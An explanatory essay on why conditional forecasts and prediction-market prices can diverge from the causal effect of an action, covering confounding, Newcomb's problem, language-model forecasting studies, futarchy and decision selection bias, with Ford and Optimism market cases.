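The analyst then needs a set of factors that blocks every back-door path and includes no effects of the action. With those factors in place of W, the second formula above gives the right answer. If no back-door paths are open to begin with, P(Y|X) equals P(Y|do(X)) and no adjustment is necessary.

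Adjusting for the warning is enough here, even if nobody observes the fault, because the fault affects the managers' choice only through the warning. If rumours about the fault also swayed them, a second path would remain open. The adjustment should also leave out effects of the action. An analyst who compared only launches with equally many faults remaining on release day would find little benefit from delay, because testing helps by removing faults. Where the outcome caused the action, adjusting for a third factor cannot block the path between them.

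The data don't show whether the diagram is complete. Anyone who adjusts only for the warning assumes that nothing else links the managers' choice to the risk.

### How the point reached prediction markets

Suppose traders know every figure in the example but not whether the managers have a warning this time. A contract on an incident, conditional on delay, sells for 8.4 cents, which matches the 8.4% risk if someone forced a delay. The chance of a delay is 26%, and the probability of an incident given a delay is 21.7%, so the expected profit from buying is 0.26 × (0.217 − 0.084), or about 3.5 cents. Even traders who believe that delaying makes launches safer will buy until the price reaches 21.7 cents. Likewise, the contract conditional on release will settle at 6.2 cents.

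Hanson raised the problem in the slides on conditional markets, which seem to date from 2002. If traders expect the decision-makers to use information that the traders lack, prices can favor a choice that the traders' own information counts against. Hanson called this decision selection bias, noted that it was related to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, and judged it uncommon.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. American voters choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush open a prediction market to find out whether their choice affects that risk. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them. Clinton wins in two of those four and Bush in the other two, and an attack follows in one of each candidate's two states.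 In the remaining three states, a rebel overthrows Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins in one of these and Bush in two. Everyone knows all this, and knows that swapping the winner would change nothing in any state.

The risk of an attack is therefore 2/7 whichever candidate the voters install. But an attack happens in one of the three states of the world where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the market prices imply risks of 1/3 and 1/4. Voters who rely on these prices will choose Bush, even though installing him does not lower the risk.

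A reader objected that if Kim's fate were known before the election, everyone could take it into account. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when something that affects both the decision and the outcome happens after traders bet but before the decision is made. Separate markets for each possible fate would recover the right answer, since 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7. However, each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of combinations to trade on, and traders may disagree about what the confounders are.

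*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) applied the argument to a real play-money market. The market gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related markets implied 5.4% if NATO did not. Clashes between NATO and Russian planes might well explain the difference. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things, such as sending tanks, and that information alone could have raised the market's estimate.

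Careful timing helps prevent reverse causation. If traders bet on a company's share price two years from now, conditional on the company firing its chief executive within a month, the later price can't have caused the firing. A hidden confounder can still distort the prediction. Dynomight imagines a new owner who hates the chief executive and, after the firing, will wreck the company out of spite. The firing then predicts a low share price even if the chief executive was terrible.

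A decision can also depend on information about how well the action works. In *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, philh (2024) describes a hypothetical law that would raise the chance of some event from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs only if the answer is 10%. The market conditional on signing should then trade at 10%, although signing without the study would give a 9% chance. The two figures differ because the president signs only if the law has the larger effect, as a competent decision-maker would. Nothing causes both the signing and the event independently of the law.

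### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that Hanson mentioned, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a very accurate predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

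Evidential decision theory ranks actions by their expected value, using the conditional probability P(Y|X). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and a player who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Taking the second box can't change what is in the first, so taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the first contains the million.

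In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Allan Gibbard and William Harper compared causal and evidential calculations of expected utility. The causal calculation weights each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual, "if I did this, that would happen", while the evidential one uses the probability of the outcome given the action. They favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and accepted that people who do so will leave poorer if the predictor rewards the opposite choice. More recent versions of the causal calculation, including one discussed in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022), use P(Y|do(X)) instead of the probability of a counterfactual.

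The debate over evidential decision theory is unsettled. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with David Lewis that the theory recommends "managing the news", or choosing actions because they would be good signs. But they think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove this, since some rival theories, such as the functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), also favour taking one box.

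Traders in a conditional market would arrive at the evidential numbers, valuing the player's winnings at about $990,000 if the player takes one box and $11,000 if the player takes both. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) reports that Caspar Oesterheld used Newcomb's problem as the example in a 2017 post and stated the general conclusion in its title, *Futarchy implements evidential decision theory*.

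If ordinary decisions resembled Newcomb's problem, the value of market advice would depend on which decision theory is right. Dynomight treats the problem as ordinary confounding, as in any study without random assignment, and this is correct for the release decision. Vassend's discussion of a standard medical example shows why. Suppose that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. A crude evidential theorist would give up smoking because it is evidence of having the gene. A more careful one would first consider any evidence of the gene they already had, such as the craving for a cigarette that it produces, which the philosopher Ellery Eells called a "tickle". Once smokers know about the craving, lighting the cigarette gives them no further evidence about their genes.

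The managers know whether they have had a warning, just as the smoker knows whether he has the craving. If they have had one, the risk is 50% without a delay and 30% with one. If they haven't, it is 5% without a delay and 3% with one. Delaying is therefore safer under both theories. The figures of 21.7% and 6.2% are right for someone who doesn't know about the warning, but evidential decision theory does not require managers to replace their own probabilities with an outsider's.

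Evidential and causal decision theory would disagree only if the managers' choice still gave them evidence after they had considered everything else they knew. Suppose a hostile insider can predict the managers' choices almost perfectly, and has already sabotaged the model if the insider predicted a delay. The three months of testing that a delay allows would catch some of the sabotage. Delaying is then strong evidence of sabotage, even for managers who understand their own reasons completely, but it still makes an incident less likely than it would have been without the delay. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, says that the theories are incompatible whenever causal and evidential beliefs differ in this way. Release decisions rarely involve such a predictor, though an AI system's behaviour may be easier to predict than a management team's.

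Evidential decision theory doesn't remove the need to find confounders. Vassend points out that evidential theorists who get the smoking case right are in effect conditioning on the confounders, whatever they call them. For an overseer reading a conditional forecast, the useful question is which facts unknown to the forecaster will affect the decision.

### The probability of an "if" sentence

The answer to "How likely is an incident if we delay?" could be 21.7% or 8.4%, depending on what the question means. One might try to choose between them by asking how likely the sentence "if we delay, there will be an incident" is to be true. Stalnaker proposed that this probability equals the conditional probability of an incident given a delay.

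David Lewis proved in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976) that no interpretation of "if A, then C" makes its probability equal the probability of C given A for every A and C and every reasonable set of beliefs. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the beliefs distinguish very few possibilities.

The proof begins by assuming that the probability of "if the developer delays, there will be an incident" always equals the probability of an incident given a delay, even after someone learns something new. A person who learns that an incident will happen must then be certain of the sentence, because the probability of an incident given a delay is now one. A person who learns that no incident will happen must give the sentence a probability of zero. Before anyone learns either, the sentence's probability must be the average of one and zero, weighted by the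 chances of an incident and of no incident. That average equals the overall chance of an incident, which is 10.2% in the example, but the conditional probability was 21.7%. The two could be equal only if delays and incidents were statistically independent.

Lewis also worked out the probability of Stalnaker's "if" sentence. To find P(Y|X), we discard the possibilities in which X is false and scale up the rest. Lewis instead moved the probability of each possibility in which X is false to the nearest possible world in which X is true, a procedure called imaging. The probability of a launch that went ahead without a warning moves to a delayed launch without a warning. Warnings therefore keep their 20% share, and the risk is 8.4%.

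Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* shows that interventional probabilities are imaging probabilities in any structural causal model without causal loops. They are also conditional probabilities in a sense that Huber defines, but they do not generally equal P(Y|X), as the example shows. So P(Y|do(X)) is plausibly what people mean by "if we delayed", at least if Stalnaker's account of nearness is roughly right.

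### What a language model reports

The text that language models learn from contains information about both correlations and the effects of interventions. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that training on a fixed body of text captures P(Y|X) but not P(Y|do(X)), since the model never acts and sees what follows. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that scientific writing is full of statements about interventions, such as that clamping one variable breaks the correlation between two others, and that a model learns what these statements assert by being trained to predict them. This second argument seems right but incomplete. A model can learn from an article, without running a test, that three months of testing usually removes certain faults. But it will also have read many news stories about delayed products that failed, from which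 it may learn a correlation between delay and failure that is not the effect of delaying.

Training on outcomes pushes an adviser towards P(Y|X). Suppose the adviser can't see the warning, forecasts incidents for launches that the developer then delays, and is graded by the quadratic score. If it reports 8.4% rather than 21.7%, its expected score falls by 2 × 0.133², or about 0.035. The better the training works, the more reliably the adviser will report 21.7%, which misleads the managers. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, proves a related result about choosing. A system that repeats whatever has gone best before ends up following evidential decision theory.

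Training a model on more experimental data doesn't necessarily help. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained models on artificial worlds in which X and Y were negatively correlated even though X raised Y, much like delay and safety in the release example. The share of training data that came from interventions was set at six levels, from none to all, and the models' corrected accuracy at identifying the sign of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. These tests are small and artificial, but they are evidence against assuming that a model will learn which data to weight more heavily.

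*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that deriving an interventional probability requires both causal assumptions and accurate figures for how things are distributed in the world. A model with the right causal links between warnings, delays and incidents, but the wrong estimate that half of all launches had a warning, would put the risk after a delay at 16.5%.

Language models use causal information reasonably well when the task describes the causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that small causal networks predicted the models' probability judgments well, and even better when the models reasoned step by step. Causal reasoning is harder when the model has to supply the causal structure itself, as with a real policy.

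He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four models on 40 policies whose effects economists and social scientists had already estimated, using randomised trials or methods designed to imitate them. He calls these effects counterfactuals, but they are average effects. Each model was asked about each policy ten times in each of five prompt styles, for 8,000 trials in total, and 79.6% of the answers were correct. That figure overstates the models' ability, because 14 of the policies had yes-or-no questions and the correct answer was "no" for at least 13 of them. The models were right 98.7% of the time on those 14. On the other 26, where they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69.3% of the time.

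On those 26 policies, GPT-5.2 was right 94.3% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 only 51.7%, so the questions may well be easy for newer models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 72% to 93.1%. Mentioning a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect lowered it to 34.2%. The models were right 39% of the time on one of the hardest cases, a well-known study in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres introduced fines for lateness. All of the studies were prominent enough that they were probably in the training data, so the test measures how well models recall and apply published findings, and is weak evidence of how well they would do on policies nobody has studied.

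Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoids that problem by asking about results that came out after the models' training data ended. Vivalt took public plans for economics experiments, nearly all randomised, and had models forecast each effect's size without web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from papers released since May.

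Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the experiments. On the questions where this can be adjusted for, the adjusted error is 0.015, against 0.038 for always predicting no effect. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

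This is good evidence that language models can forecast effects, not only correlations. In a randomised experiment there are no back-door paths, so the difference between the groups is the effect. For the same reason, the study can't show what a model does when the two probabilities differ. Each question named the treatment and the comparison group, whereas managers who ask "what if we delayed?" leave the adviser to guess why they would delay. Vivalt also notes that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast.

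Outside randomised trials, researchers have to score answers about what would have happened under a different option against another estimate. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-3.5 the outcome of a loan and asked what would have happened at another interest rate, for instance 13.08% instead of 14.99%. GPT-3.5's answers about repayment and its timing matched those of a statistical model in 53.8% of cases. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so interest rates and defaults would be correlated even if higher payments caused no defaults, and either model's answers could reflect that correlation instead of the effect of the rate. The agreement rate doesn't show which model was wrong when their answers differed.

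In *No Note Is an Island* (2026), models and twelve people forecast 40 outcomes of five policy changes affecting crowdsourced fact-checking on the Chinese platform Weibo. To decide the correct answers, the researchers fit a regression to activity before each change, project what would have happened without it, and call an outcome "stable" if it differs from the projection by up to 20%. A forecaster who expected an unrelated news event to raise activity in the same weeks would get credit for predicting an effect of the policy.

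A more direct test would ask a model for both quantities in a case with a known confounder. Simple arithmetic gives one way to tell them apart. Conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each choice is, must average to the overall probability:

0.26 × 21.7% + 0.74 × 6.2% = 10.2%.

Interventional probabilities need not average to the outcome's overall probability. In the example, the same weights give 0.26 × 8.4% + 0.74 × 14%, or 12.5%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes conditional questions, such as whether the space industry will pass $1 trillion in annual revenue given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives. A model that answered these with interventional probabilities could fail a check of this sum while giving managers what they need. But a failed check wouldn't prove that a model was doing this, because *Logically Consistent Accurate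 Forecasts* (2026) finds that models' forecasts of related events usually contradict each other when the models are asked for each one separately.

The wording of a question can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, largely because they are richer, thinner and healthier in other ways. A forecaster who thinks vitamin D does nothing should still give a lower risk of death for "a person with high vitamin D", but should expect no benefit from a programme that hands out vitamin D at random. Managers can similarly ask about a delay that someone outside the company imposes for reasons unrelated to the model. If they have had a warning, they should also tell the adviser about it, whose answer for an immediate release would then be 50%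 instead of 6.2%.

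## Futarchy and the bias that cancelled bets create

In the release example, prices were misleading because the managers acted on a warning that traders couldn't see. The managers could remove that cause by promising to take whichever option the prices favour. A private warning would then affect the decision only if someone traded on it, so the price conditional on a delay might measure the effect of a delay. Hanson's futarchy would bind a whole government to this kind of promise.

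### Letting prices choose

Futarchy divides a decision between voters, who choose what they want, and traders, who bet on how to get it. For a single proposal, it works like this:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and set a date for calculating it. Hanson calls his version GDP+.
2. Someone proposes a policy.
3. Two markets open. In both, traders buy and sell a contract whose payout rises with the later value of the measure. Trades in the first market stand only if the policy passes, and trades in the second stand only if it fails.
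4. At a set time, the policy passes if the first price is higher than the second.
5. The organiser refunds everyone in the market whose condition failed. Once officials have calculated the measure, the organiser pays the holders of contracts in the other market.

The developer could do the same with an index from 0 to 100 that rises with revenue and falls steeply after an incident. If the release contract closes at 71 and the delay contract at 74, the developer delays the release and refunds bets on the release contract. A year later, it pays the holders of delay contracts according to the index.

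Organisations could also use the markets for smaller choices. Notes from Open Philanthropy (2014) give Hanson's example of an aid organisation that opens markets on how much a water purification project would reduce a region's mortality rate, does the same for competing projects, and compares the predicted effects. Hanson would also like markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter.

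A reader of Dynomight's 2025 critique of futarchy put the hope about causes in terms of a diagram. If the organisers keep their promise, the only arrow into the decision comes from the prices. A hidden fault in the developer's model can still influence the decision, but only through traders who know something about it:

decision ← closing prices ← traders' information ← fault → incident.

In the diagram, the back-door path is blocked for anyone who knows the closing prices, because they learn nothing new from the decision. The path is open for traders who bet a week earlier, since they don't know those prices. The diagram therefore supports a narrower claim than the reader's conclusion that prices in such a market are causal estimates.

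### Two coins

Dynomight starts with a bent coin. A buyer thinks the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so a contract that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose the seller will scan the coin before the flip to find its true bias, and will refund the buyer unless heads is more likely than tails. The bet then stands only if the coin has the 60% chance, so the contract is worth 60 cents even though the buyer has learned nothing about the coin.

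Next, Dynomight replaces the scanner with other traders. The bet stands only if the contract's final price is above 50 cents. If the other traders together know more than the buyer, they are more likely to push the price that high when the coin is good. The buyer should therefore pay more than 40 cents, but less than with a perfect scanner.

In the summer of 2025, Bolton Bailey turned a two-coin version into a real market on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin, and Bailey reveals which way B is rigged 24 hours before the markets close. He then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 a contract if it lands heads, and refunds trades on the other coin.

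Everyone knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, but coin B's price rose to about 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an issue of the site's newsletter. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to close the gap, but the gap remained.

A buyer's break-even price explains why. Suppose the buyer pays M for a contract on B, and assume that an all-heads B always wins the flip. Let c be the chance that Bailey cancels B's market if B turns out to be all-tails. There are three possible results:

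- With probability 0.59, B is all-heads and the contract pays $1.
- With probability 0.41 × c, B is all-tails, its market is void, and the buyer gets M back.
- With probability 0.41 × (1 − c), B is all-tails but Bailey flips it anyway, because its price somehow stayed above A's. The contract pays nothing.

The buyer breaks even when M = 0.59 + 0.41cM, which gives

M = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c).

The price would be 59 cents if Bailey were certain not to cancel B's market (c = 0), and $1 if traders were sure to abandon an all-tails B (c = 1). A price of 90 cents implies that c is 84%, so traders allowed a 16% chance that Bailey would flip a coin that everyone knew to be all-tails. That caution may reflect pranksters, inattention, or doubt about the rules. B's price exceeds A's once c passes about 4%.

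The market's final choice was nonetheless sound. Prices had a day to adjust after Bailey revealed what kind of coin B was, and Dynomight grants that they reflected causes correctly when trading closed. Flipping B if it is all-heads and A otherwise gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, compared with 60% for flipping A from the start. The 90-cent price would have misled only someone who read it before the reveal and took it as B's chance of landing heads.

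The newsletter objects that the case is artificial, because real traders never know the odds exactly and no one schedules a perfect revelation for the day before a decision. It compares the flaw in the two-coin market to gerrymandering, which designers of a republic have to guard against but which doesn't refute the idea of a republic. The charge of artificiality misses the point, because exact odds make the error easy to see but aren't needed to produce it. The error requires only that traders expect news, and organisations often arrange for news to arrive just before they decide. If the developer has commissioned a safety test that will report on the last day of trading, release is equivalent to coin B, because traders can bet on a safe release knowing that they will probably get their money back if the report is bad.

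### Why no payout formula repairs the price

Dynomight then asked whether a cleverer payout could make traders bid what they believe, and proved that none can. Suppose a trader pays x for a contract on an outcome Z, the market closes at price Y, and the organiser pays f(x, Y, Z). The function f can be anything at all, with one restriction. If Y ends below some threshold c, the organiser cancels the bet and returns x. The trader's expected payout is then

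x × P(Y < c) + P(Y ≥ c) × E[f(x, Y, Z) | Y ≥ c].

This doesn't depend on what Z would have been in the cases where the price ends below c, so two traders can disagree about those cases and still have exactly the same reason to buy. Suppose both think there is an even chance that the price of a safe release ends above c. They agree about everything that might happen if it does, including a 95% chance that the release goes well. If the price ends below c, the developer holds the model back. One trader thinks a release in that case would have had a 90% chance of going well, and the other thinks 50%. Their overall estimates for releasing are therefore 92.5% and 72.5%. Every possible f gives them the same expected payout at every price, so no f can lead both to report their own estimate.

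In the first version of the proof, Dynomight assumed only that the two traders expect the same average value of Z when the bet stands. Baram Sosis pointed out in the comments that this isn't enough. One trader might expect Z to be exactly 50, while the other expects 0 or 100 with equal probability. Both averages are 50, but a payout that grows with the square of Z would be worth twice as much to the second trader. Dynomight then made the stronger assumption that both traders expect the same joint distribution of Y and Z when the bet stands, and the conclusion still held.

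The theorem covers every payout formula because it is almost a restatement of the refund rule. Whatever the formula, the organiser pays nothing for knowledge about a cancelled option. The proof doesn't show how large the resulting error is, and it doesn't cover designs that sometimes carry out an option that lost on price, for example by occasionally choosing at random.

One reader objected that futarchy has two markets, so the threshold c is the price of the other option rather than a constant. When the first market is void, the second one stands, and its traders are paid for being right about those cases. Dynomight replied that c can be a random variable added to the payout function, and the same proof still works. The reply is correct because the second market pays on a different outcome. When Bailey flips coin B, the contracts on B pay according to how B lands, so nobody in either market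 earns anything for knowing how A would have landed.

But the same reader made a better point, that futarchy doesn't need unbiased prices. It only needs the better option to have the higher price when the decision is made, and that can happen even if both prices are inflated.

### The trader who tips the decision

The commenter So8res defended this weaker claim, arguing that the comparison with a scanner works only for bids that don't change which option wins. Suppose a trader believes that a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the organiser will flip it only if the price ends above 50 cents. Buying at 45 cents is reasonable, since the price will pass 50 only if someone has found out that the coin is better than it looks. But if the trader accidentally pushes the price from 40 to 51 cents with five minutes left, the trader should sell, because a rise caused by the trader's own bid isn't evidence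 that anyone knows more about the coin.

So8res held that nobody should lift an option into first place unless they think it is worth choosing, but that prices for options far from winning can be badly wrong. So8res's example is a market on cancer treatments where one option is cutting off the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that scans will show this to be the best treatment, and otherwise it is a terrible idea. Traders can safely bid it up while it is losing, because they will get their money back unless the scans favour it. If it is about to win without a scan to justify it, they have to sell.

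Another commenter gave a short argument for the same conclusion. Suppose every trader in the two-coin market knew only the published odds, and all of them paid more than 60 cents for B in the hope that someone else would discover what it was. B would win, but because nobody had done the research they were counting on, they would all lose money on contracts worth 59 cents each.

Dynomight accepted part of this. A trader who knows they are making the final bid has reason to bid what they believe, because they know what the closing price will be. But if only the last bid is honest, traders have a reason to wait until the final seconds, which leaves little time for the price to reflect what many people know.

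### Price, then information, then decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in both of Dynomight's coin markets are far from B's true 59%, and that taking them at face value would be a mistake. He attributes the gap to a sequence in which traders set a price, then information comes out, and then someone makes a decision that reflects it. This is decision selection bias, and Hanson advises avoiding the sequence.

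The second of the two markets is the harder test, because there the bias lasts until trading closes. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the markets close at once and the organiser flips the dearer coin. On a 2, the organiser reveals B's nature. Any other number changes nothing. The reveal is therefore as likely to come before the close as after it. If B is dearer than A and is all-tails, the chance that its market is void is one half, and the formula gives

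M = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41 × 0.5) = 0.74.

With B at 74 cents and A at 60, an early close leads the organiser to flip the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But under the same rules, a coin B with a 43% chance of being all-heads would still sell for slightly more than A, and an early close would then lower the chance of heads by 17 points.

So8res's argument fails in this market. A trader who lifts B from 59 to 61 cents puts it in first place, knowing that nobody has discovered anything. The purchase is still worth about 71 cents, because traders may learn B's nature before the markets close, and if the news is bad the trader gets a refund. The trader whose bid changes the decision has reason to bid their true belief only if no more information will arrive before the decision. In this sense, So8res and Hanson rely on the same condition.

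Hanson proposes splitting up the second market so that, just before each moment when the organiser might have to choose, traders would bet on three options: flip A, flip B, or wait and decide later. No new information could then emerge between the price and the choice. The developer could likewise offer "wait for the test report" as a separate option, so that the possibility of waiting doesn't inflate the price of releasing. Hanson also recommends letting insiders trade, announcing the moment of decision clearly, measuring prices over a short period, and paying traders extra for information just before that period begins.

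Hanson thinks the problem is uncommon. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he considers a company whose board will learn exactly what its shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only a range for each. Suppose, using simpler numbers than his, that the shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses the chief executive, and either $80 or $115, with equal probability, if it doesn't. Based on what traders know, dismissal is better, at $100 against an average of $97.50. But the board will learn the true figure before deciding, and will keep the chief executive only if the shares would be worth $115. The conditional prices are therefore $115 for keeping and $100 for dismissing, which favours keeping the chief executive even though dismissal is better on average.

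Hanson chose his example as a worst case. He drew the same diagram for many other correlations between the two values, found that reversals were rare, and took this as evidence that the problem is rare. But the diagrams don't show how often real boards and governments face an option that is uncertain in this way, and they would presumably turn to a market mostly when they are very uncertain.

### The Bronze Bull

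Hanson's remedies assume the bias comes from outside the market, from a manager's secret or a scheduled report. The Bronze Bull argument is meant to show that traders can create the bias themselves.

Someone proposes a giant bronze statue of a bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. It would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. Suppose traders all believe that a market approves such extravagance mainly when the economy is strong. Approval would then suggest that traders as a group expect good times, and rejection that they probably expect bad ones.

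Suppose welfare will be 100 in good times and 60 in bad, both are equally likely, and the statue costs 2 points either way. Traders think that the market would approve it in 70% of cases when good times are coming and in 30% when bad times are. By Bayes' rule, approval raises the chance of good times to 70% and rejection lowers it to 30%. The two contracts are then worth

- if the statue passes: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 − 2 = 86
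- if it fails: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72.

The statue wins by 14 points, even though everyone knows it does harm. A trader who priced the contracts only by the statue's effect would lose money.

A useful policy can fail for the same reason. A government that passes a rescue package before a recession may seem to confirm that a recession is coming. Delay could give the same impression in the developer's market. If traders believe delay wins mostly when trouble is coming, so that the 70% and 30% are swapped, delay will trade at 77 and release at 88, even though delay adds 5 points to the index.

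A belief like this can last because it helps traders decide where to put their money. A trader with private news of bad times could sell in both markets, but one will be voided and the money in it will earn nothing. If everyone expects the statue to fail in bad times, the trader can put most of the money into the market that probably won't be voided. Economists call an outcome that persists only because everyone expects it a sunspot equilibrium.

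The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the 70% and 30% instead of deriving them from how people trade. If the approval contract were always the more expensive one, the market would approve the statue in both good times and bad. Approval would no longer indicate which it was, so the approval contract would fall to 78. The rejection contract could stay underpriced, because the statue would never be rejected and every bet on that contract would be refunded. But a trader who noticed this could buy rejection contracts until their price passed 78. The statue would then be rejected, and each contract would be worth 80 on average. So8res's reply therefore refutes the Bronze Bull argument when all traders have the same information.

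The reply is much weaker when different traders know different things. Someone who buys the rejection contract can't tell whether the sellers are superstitious or have heard that a recession is coming. They also can't be sure what the closing prices will be, because prices don't yet reflect everything other traders know. The sequence Hanson warns about, in which prices are set, then information arrives, then the decision is made, can therefore occur within an ordinary trading period. A short final period reduces the problem if prices already reflect most of what traders know by then. The bias is most plausible when knowledge is scattered among many people, which is also when a market would be most useful.

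### Paying to win

So8res's argument also assumes that traders want to make money in the market. A person who gains from the decision itself may be willing to lose money on the contracts. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a proposer who would receive $1 million if a proposal passes. The proposer must hold the price of an asset, conditional on passage, at $1.02, and overpays by 4 cents for each unit that sceptical traders sell. The proposer loses money only if traders sell more than 25 million units. If they sell 10 million, the proposer spends $400,000 to gain $1 million. If the proposal fails anyway, the proposer gets the stake back under the refund rule.

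Pushing down the price of a rival option can cost a trader even less. A trader who wants the developer to release can sell the delay contract until its price drops below that of release. The developer then releases, the delay market is cancelled, and the trader loses nothing on it. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, ran two versions of an online experiment on markets with this feature, where someone used the prices to choose among risky options. How much people manipulated the market depended on how simple it was. The risk of manipulation also complicates Hanson's advice to let insiders trade, because the insiders whose knowledge would inform the prices are often the people with most to gain from the decision.

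### Ford's car features

Ford ran prediction markets for its employees in the mid-2000s, and some were conditional. Traders bet on whether a proposed car feature would attract enough customer interest if Ford tested it in market research, which was too expensive to do for every idea. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied the data and found that high prices were about right, while low and middling prices were far too optimistic. Features whose contracts fell below their starting price never reached the required level of interest.

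Decision selection bias would produce this pattern. An employee may think a built-in vacuum cleaner is a silly idea and still reason that if Ford pays to test it, someone must know something in its favour. The price then reflects the chance of success given that Ford tests the feature, which is higher than the employee's estimate for the feature itself.

Part of the apparent optimism may come from comparing conditional prices with outcomes that never happened. Ford told the researchers that it had never shown some of these features to customers and may have refunded the bets on them, although the data counted them as failures. Ford also changed the rules partway through, because paying out on real results would have shown employees which features it had tested and how well they did. Managers chose the features, so the markets don't show what happens when market prices determine the choice.

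### Grants chosen by market

In 2025, Optimism, a blockchain network whose users help to govern it, ran a contest that used market prices to choose some grant recipients. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes how a market and the network's usual Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project received 100,000 of the network's OP tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets that users had deposited with the projects on a group of linked blockchains. After the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades in play money. They were asked to estimate how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant.

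The forecasts for the five winners totaled about $239 million, but a council member who replied to the findings put the actual growth at about $31 million. The market's first choice, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million and ended with no deposits on these blockchains, apparently because people had misunderstood which deposits would count.

Decision selection bias probably explains little of this error, because the average price over the last 24 hours of trading determined the winners, leaving little time for news to come out before the decision. Other causes are easier to see. Traders used play money, so they could inflate forecasts without risking real money. Every project's market opened at 50 million, and the top ten forecasts all ended between $37 million and $59 million. Teams could also back their own projects. In Optimism's discussion forum, one participant with only 100 play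 tokens hesitated to sell because the sale would have changed the top five.

Futarchy can tolerate inflated forecasts if it ranks the options correctly, and the market did better at ranking than at forecasting. Deposits with its five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits with the council's top five. Two projects were on both lists, and most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of fifth place. The market's picks included the two best performers and also the worst. Because the lists differed by only three projects each, this is very weak evidence for either method. The council member added that the council had received little more than a list of names and that a random selection would have been a better comparison. Optimism answered that the council had been free to gather information as it usually does.

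Even a perfect ranking by growth would not have shown which grants did the most good. Forecasters predicted how much a project would grow with a grant, so a project that would grow by $40 million with or without one should get the same forecast as a project that needed the grant to grow that much. One forecaster reported feeling that they were betting on the whole project rather than on its use of the grant, and suspected that this favoured mature projects that needed the money least. Hanson's design includes a second market, conditional on rejection, so that the outcomes expected with and without the grant can be compared.

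Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tried to isolate the grants' effect. The projects in fifth and sixth place had almost identical prices, 0.41237 and 0.41201, but only the fifth received a grant. If projects just above and below the cut-off are otherwise alike, which of them receive grants is nearly random, and the difference in their later growth measures the grants' effect. A first comparison suggested that grants raised deposits. After the analysis accounted for how each project had been growing since December 2024, the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

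Earlier growth is thus a likely confounder, because projects that were already doing well attracted grants and kept doing well. The analysis can't rule out that the grants helped, because its 8,514 daily observations come from only 22 projects, five of which had grants.

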